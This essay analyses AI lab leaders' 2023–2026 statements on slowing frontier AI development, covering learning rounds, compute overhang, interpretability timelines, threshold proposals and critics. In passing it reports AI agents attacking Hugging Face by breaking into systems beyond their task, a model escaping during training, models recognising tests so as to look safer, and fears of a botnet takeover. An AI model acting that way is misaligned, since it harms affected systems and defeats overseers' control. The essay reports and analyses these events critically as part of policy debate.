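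The US government is also against slowing down. In September 2026 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, so the executive branch is unlikely to support Amodei's proposed law soon. But the White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed that month, does support independent evaluators, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity limits under it. The accord is voluntary, however, so it cannot bind a company that decides to go faster.

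Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Fist and Khan are more cautious in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They say slowing down could delay new medicines and other large benefits, and they are uncertain how soon AI will automate AI research. They recommend that the government prepare now with measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This seems a sensible minimum, but preparation also takes time. Zvi reports that Christiano, who thinks very little time is left, wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

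## What lab leaders have said about the conflict

Slowing down gives the labs more time, but nobody can tell whether it gives them enough without an estimate of how much safety work remains. Lab leaders are better placed than most people to make that estimate. To reconcile short forecasts with gradual safety work, a leader would have to admit that they conflict and state how much time or how many rounds of learning the lab needs, what it must learn first, and what it will do if it doesn't learn it. Since 2023, lab leaders have become much franker about the conflict. They have given few numbers, and their promises about what they will do if the learning fails are strong but vague.

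### OpenAI's case for arriving early

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI distinguished how soon AGI might arrive from how fast the *takeoff*, the progression from the first AGI to much more capable successors, might be. Many people at the company thought an early arrival and a slow takeoff would be the safest combination. They expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and the takeoff slower. They thought a slow takeoff would give labs time to solve safety problems by experiment.

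It seems odd to want short timelines when they are the source of the conflict. The argument makes more sense if only part of the time before critical capability is useful for learning. Let t₁ be the date when models first show the failures that matter, t₂ the date of critical capability, and c the length of a learning round. The number of useful rounds is then at most

(t₂ − t₁) / c, rounded down.

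Short timelines can be compatible with gradual learning, but only if starting early lengthens the period when models are worth studying and doesn't just move its start and end forward. If critical capability is twenty years away but models become worth studying only in the last six months, a lab has time for one four-month round of study. If critical capability is five years away and models are worth studying for the last three years, it has time for nine rounds.

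### Did building AI early prevent a compute overhang?

OpenAI expected a longer useful period from an early start because it would leave less of a *compute overhang*, which is existing computing power that nobody has yet used for AI. If chips improve for twenty years before anyone discovers how to build AGI, the discoverer can use all that hardware at once, and capability may leap. If labs instead build the best AI they can each year, they use up the hardware as it appears.

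This wrongly assumes that the supply of chips grows at much the same rate whatever the labs do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that after seeing consistent gains from scaling around 2017, the company sought "much more compute than we had originally planned". By October 2025 it was planning a $1.4 trillion expansion of its computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. OpenAI was paying for new hardware as well as using what already existed.

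Suppose the stock of suitable chips would double every two years without an AI boom but every year with one. After four years of the boom, the stock is 16 times its original size instead of 4 times, so anyone who then finds a much better training method has four times as much hardware to use it on.

The argument is partly right, because labs have used most of their new chips and capability has risen fairly steadily on the Epoch index since late 2024. But because of the build-out in computing power, a much better training method would now produce a bigger leap. The build-out also complicates pacing, because if labs stop training but keep building data centres, they accumulate unused computing power and may progress faster when they resume.

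OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly fast, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Labs need time most in those stages, but the stages may be too short for even one round of learning.

### OpenAI's promise to reconsider deployment

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to deploy weaker systems and learn from them, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the downsides outweighed the benefits. Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It did not say how it would measure any of these or how bad they would have to get.

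The company has partly kept this promise by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and twice pausing work on its strongest models. However, a promise about deployment doesn't cover a model still inside the lab. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and the September escape during training. OpenAI had foreseen part of this problem in 2023, when it wrote that labs might at some point need independent review before training, and that the most advanced ones might have to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

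It also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. In September 2026, Pachocki warned that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence. He was not confident that the ratio would rise enough, though he did not claim that it had fallen.

### Amodei's two dates for interpretability

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a network mean, becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. He compared this to how doctors use an MRI scan. He also repeated that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and worried that this would be before interpretability was ready.

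If both estimates are right, the scan will be ready sometime between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after the AI it is supposed to examine. Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 was to reliably detect most problems in a model. That would help, but it could still miss a rare and catastrophic problem.

Amodei proposed gaining time by using export controls on chips to keep China behind. If the controls gave democracies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to make interpretability work. He was very concerned about deploying powerful AI without better interpretability, but he did not promise to withhold a model. He also estimated how long labs would need to learn to interpret their models, and admitted that this might come too late.

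### Bacteria and the case against a pause in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems stronger than GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a pause made little sense then. He questioned what a lab would do with the extra time. He writes that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so pausing to study their alignment risks seemed like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

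In other words, Amodei places t₁ after 2023, so a pause then would have added no useful rounds. The history of chain-of-thought monitoring supports his view. Pachocki says advances in reasoning models made this method possible, and OpenAI saw its first convincing results with such models only in mid-2023. A lab that had stopped earlier would have had no written reasoning of this kind to monitor.

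But some important lessons did come from weaker models. Pachocki also credits training on human feedback, which predates ChatGPT and was key to early AI assistants. Time also has uses besides studying models. Amodei now counts public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his complaint that passing laws takes time while AI advances quickly. Governments could have started on those laws in 2023, however primitive the models were. The bacteria comparison is a reasonable argument that labs would have learned little about alignment from a pause, but it doesn't show that a pause would have been useless.

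Pachocki expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023. If three years of progress made the models of 2023 as uninformative as bacteria, as the comparison implies, today's models may look just as uninformative by 2029.

Amodei could reply that models changed in an important way when they began to plan, deceive and act on their own, and that stronger models will do these things better but not differently. This is plausible, and GPT-6 Astra's restraint in situations that were not in its training is some evidence that lessons from one model apply to the next. But that evidence covers only one step between similar models. Amodei's argument requires the lessons to hold across a change at least as large as the one he uses to dismiss the models of 2023.

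### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei gave two reasons for favouring a slowdown by September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a swarm of agents with the same misalignment but greater capability could have done catastrophic damage, and he urged every frontier lab to act as if the incident had been its own.

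Amodei worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Counted from September, that would be between March and September 2027. In early December, those dates are three to nine months away, which leaves time for at most two four-month rounds and perhaps none. He presents this as a worry, not a forecast, and an internet takeover might still be reversible. But the takeover he describes would come before OpenAI's target of March 2028, and it doesn't require AI that can do every job a Nobel laureate can.

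He thinks that labs could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" and used it to advance alignment. This estimate relies on his view that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. According to the Indian Express, he would use the time to run the labs more carefully, work on alignment and interpretability, and test more thoroughly.

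At four months a round, an extra year or two would add three to six rounds. If four rounds would otherwise fit before the end of March 2028, the total would rise to between seven and ten. This is a large gain, but the extra time seems too short by Amodei's own 2025 estimate for interpretability. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, a two-year delay would move it to 2029, still before the earliest date he expected a reliable scan. The two estimates could be compatible if AI has sped up interpretability research since 2025, or if a less complete scan would be enough to reduce the risk greatly.

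### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

In his second essay on pacing, in November, Amodei says he thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds, and says the right choices can make the risks "very small".

This belief is the basis of Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic hopes to show that careful work can also succeed commercially, and so push other companies to match its practices. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He finds that those companies take more interest in the practice afterward. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being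 in the lead also accelerates the field.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing it could be safe, "we would stop".

His case for slowing down weakens part of his case against stopping. If today's models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could learn from them for years without building anything stronger. Pachocki partly answers this by arguing that safety advances, such as training on human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring, have usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. A lab that stopped completely might therefore miss methods that only later models make possible. That would justify some further progress, though not necessarily at the speed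 of a commercial race.

The promise to stop also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's view of acting alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reproduces its argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a fair objection to a temporary pause meant to influence others, but a poor reason to keep building something one believes is unsafe, and Amodei's promise suggests that he agrees. In February, however, Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Its position seems to be that it would stop if safety were impossible, but not necessarily if its own safeguards were behind schedule, though the two situations may be very hard to tell apart in practice.

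### Pachocki on what the labs have not learned

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, is the most detailed account by a lab leader of what the labs still have to learn. He strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement and fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences. He says the fundamental challenge of alignment is *generalisation*, meaning whether a model applies the values it learned in training to new situations.

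He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do what someone asked, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles even when instructions are unclear or conflict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show why value alignment matters. They followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems outside their task. Training had given them one limit without a broader understanding of why such limits exist.

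Labs mainly use two kinds of training to instil values, and Pachocki explains how each can fail. The first rewards a model for following written principles while it works on tasks. This works well on average, but only in situations that the training covers or that the model can generalise to. The second uses examples of good conduct, or steers the model towards well-behaved characters it learned about in pretraining. If the model then has to pursue very hard objectives, it may learn to use the good thoughts this training instilled to justify whatever gets the task done.

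He sees no satisfactory theory of generalisation and doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks that testing whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods themselves. This is a clear defence of gradual empirical work, since labs have no theory to use instead. But he also reports that chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main way of doing this testing, is becoming less reliable, partly because models increasingly mix private reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise.

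Pachocki sees defence as the best argument for training much smarter models quickly, because labs may need strong, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. He won't accept this as "an excuse for recklessness", and concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until labs share minimum safety standards, and writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if needed.

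Pachocki therefore admits the conflict and specifies what the labs must learn, but he gives no date beyond "much longer". OpenAI continues to direct its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't think a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers as a whole. He is describing a collective action problem, and he has considerable power over one side of it.

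### Altman's turn towards limits

Altman's public support for pacing AI development became firmer in the second half of 2026. In July he told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Fist and Khan report. Amodei's first pacing essay appeared on 12 September, and Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He added that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and matched Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

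Two days later, Altman said AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI or if power became concentrated in one person or company, according to Free Press Journal. Policies that reduce one of these dangers can worsen the other. For example, a slowdown that only the leading labs can afford might make losing control less likely but leave power in fewer hands.

Later that month, he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will remain under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). This standard is much stricter than OpenAI's 2023 promise because it applies before training. It is hard to know how strictly OpenAI applies it. The company could argue that its present models are too weak to stay out of human control for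 long, but that argument will become less convincing as the models improve. The Tribune also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They still think it is imperative to build smarter AI for science, medicine, business and cyber defence. But they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. They would limit even a perfectly aligned AI because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

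Altman and Brockman suggest that even complete success at alignment might not justify the next step. This significantly changes the gradual strategy. If alignment were the only obstacle, a lab could go as far as it liked once it had learned enough, but on their view no number of learning rounds would be enough to allow unlimited progress. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to hold back progress in the near term. After that, he says, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He accepts that these limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

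Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier lab to promise the same. In 2023, OpenAI considered it neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because superintelligence is more advanced than AGI, but the emphasis has changed. It is unclear who would decide that control was at risk, and on what evidence.

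### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Hassabis's support as more cautious than Altman's and Musk's. Neither account includes his view on how long a slowdown should last or what labs should learn during it. The 2025 strategy by Shah and colleagues, with its "anytime" approach, is a better guide to Google DeepMind's reasoning.

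Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, implying in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointing to Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His view has some merit, because if each company holds back its own unsafe models, the industry doesn't have to agree on a common pace, and a careful company doesn't have to wait for a careless one. But delaying a launch does little to prevent harm that a model causes during training, and a company may be less willing to delay when a rival is about to overtake it.

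Alberto notes that two American companies dominate the frontier, which gives some support to OpenAI's hope in 2023 that coordination would be easier if AGI arrived early. Governments have been less receptive to the call for a slowdown. Trump answered it with "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A few chief executives may reach an agreement much more easily than the states that could enforce it.

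### The critics' case

Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much time is enough. He reads the November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, though he notes that Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland thinks reducing them that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants to prevent the development of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely.

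Amodei's figures support part of this criticism. He puts the American lead at six to twelve months, so even by his estimate "an extra year or two" would use up all of it. His September plan did include global coordination as one of its three steps. But if the extra time needed is a year or two, an agreement with China or a much longer lead is almost essential.

Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement. He can point to the lack of a theory of generalisation and the decline of monitoring, both of which Pachocki acknowledges, but nobody can tell how many years these problems will take to solve. A breakthrough in monitoring could come next month, or not for twenty years. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to do while the time needed is unknown, and whether those who want to continue should have to show that a short delay is enough.

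Zvi makes a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Amodei asserts that people can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes this, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong and then stop. Zvi calls the underlying view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which careful work and moderate caution reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He grants that this is largely true of today's models, where safeguards solve most problems, but doubts that it will be true of much stronger ones.

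This is a serious gap, because Anthropic can keep its promise to stop only if it recognises when it should. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like good ones until very powerful systems exist. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Although this example involves a different lab, it shows how a lab under competitive pressure may treat uncertainty as permission to continue.

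Zvi also wants Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked for a clear statement on whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would accept such a pause, his objection is mainly about China and other rivals. Otherwise, he must think the benefits of continuing are worth the remaining risk, and he would need to show how small that risk is.

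Some critics also doubt the leaders' motives. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's call was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale, and Goertzel's title suggests that Amodei designed the slowdown to fail. Commercial motives wouldn't weaken the arguments for pacing, but they give outsiders a reason to want binding rules instead of promises.

### The leaders' best answer

The leaders can answer much of this without knowing how many learning rounds they need. They could set a threshold below critical capability and refuse to pass it until they have learned what is required, as Pachocki, Altman and Brockman now propose. If N rounds of length c take longer than the time left, the labs would wait at the threshold until they finish, so the length of the delay would depend on the evidence rather than on a forecast of N. This also answers part of Lifland's case, since the delay would last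 many years if safety turned out to need that long.

A threshold based on monitoring is also more likely than one based on alignment scores to stop a lab when its methods begin to fail, unless the model can fool the monitoring tests too. If a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, its monitoring scores get worse, which would count against going further. Alignment scores can improve when a model learns to recognise tests, making it look safer than it is.

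The answer works only if labs set the threshold low enough and every serious competitor respects it, and neither is assured. Pachocki acknowledges that it is becoming harder to know how capable models are, and nobody has agreed on a number for the first limit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after some measures of monitoring had declined further, so it has not yet applied such a rule strictly to itself. OpenAI could reasonably reply that GPT-6.2 is still below any sensible threshold, but nobody outside the company can check this without a number.

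A threshold also doesn't provide the reasons Zvi asked for to think safety is achievable. It does make the question less urgent, because a lab that really would wait indefinitely doesn't need to assume it will succeed. Altman and Brockman come closest to accepting this when they write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Amodei's promise to stop is similar, but it depends on Anthropic's own belief about safety, not on a test that outsiders could apply.

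| Lab | Admits the conflict | Time or rounds needed | What it must learn first | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes. Pachocki says that no lab can responsibly scale at full speed "for much longer" | Pachocki gives no figure | Alignment that carries over to new situations, and reliable monitoring | It would withhold further scaling, and would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The limits have no numbers yet |
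| Anthropic | Yes. Amodei wants to slow down so that work on the risks can keep up | Five to ten years for reliable interpretability (2025). "An extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk (2026) | Better alignment, interpretability and testing | "We would stop", if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely |
| Google DeepMind | Partly. Hassabis backed pacing, and Shah and colleagues warn of very little time to react | No figure in the accounts of his endorsement | Many open research problems, according to Shah and colleagues | No commitment in the accounts of his endorsement |
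| Meta | No. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary | No figure in ETV Bharat's account | Nothing specific in ETV Bharat's account | It has delayed one model over safety and security concerns |
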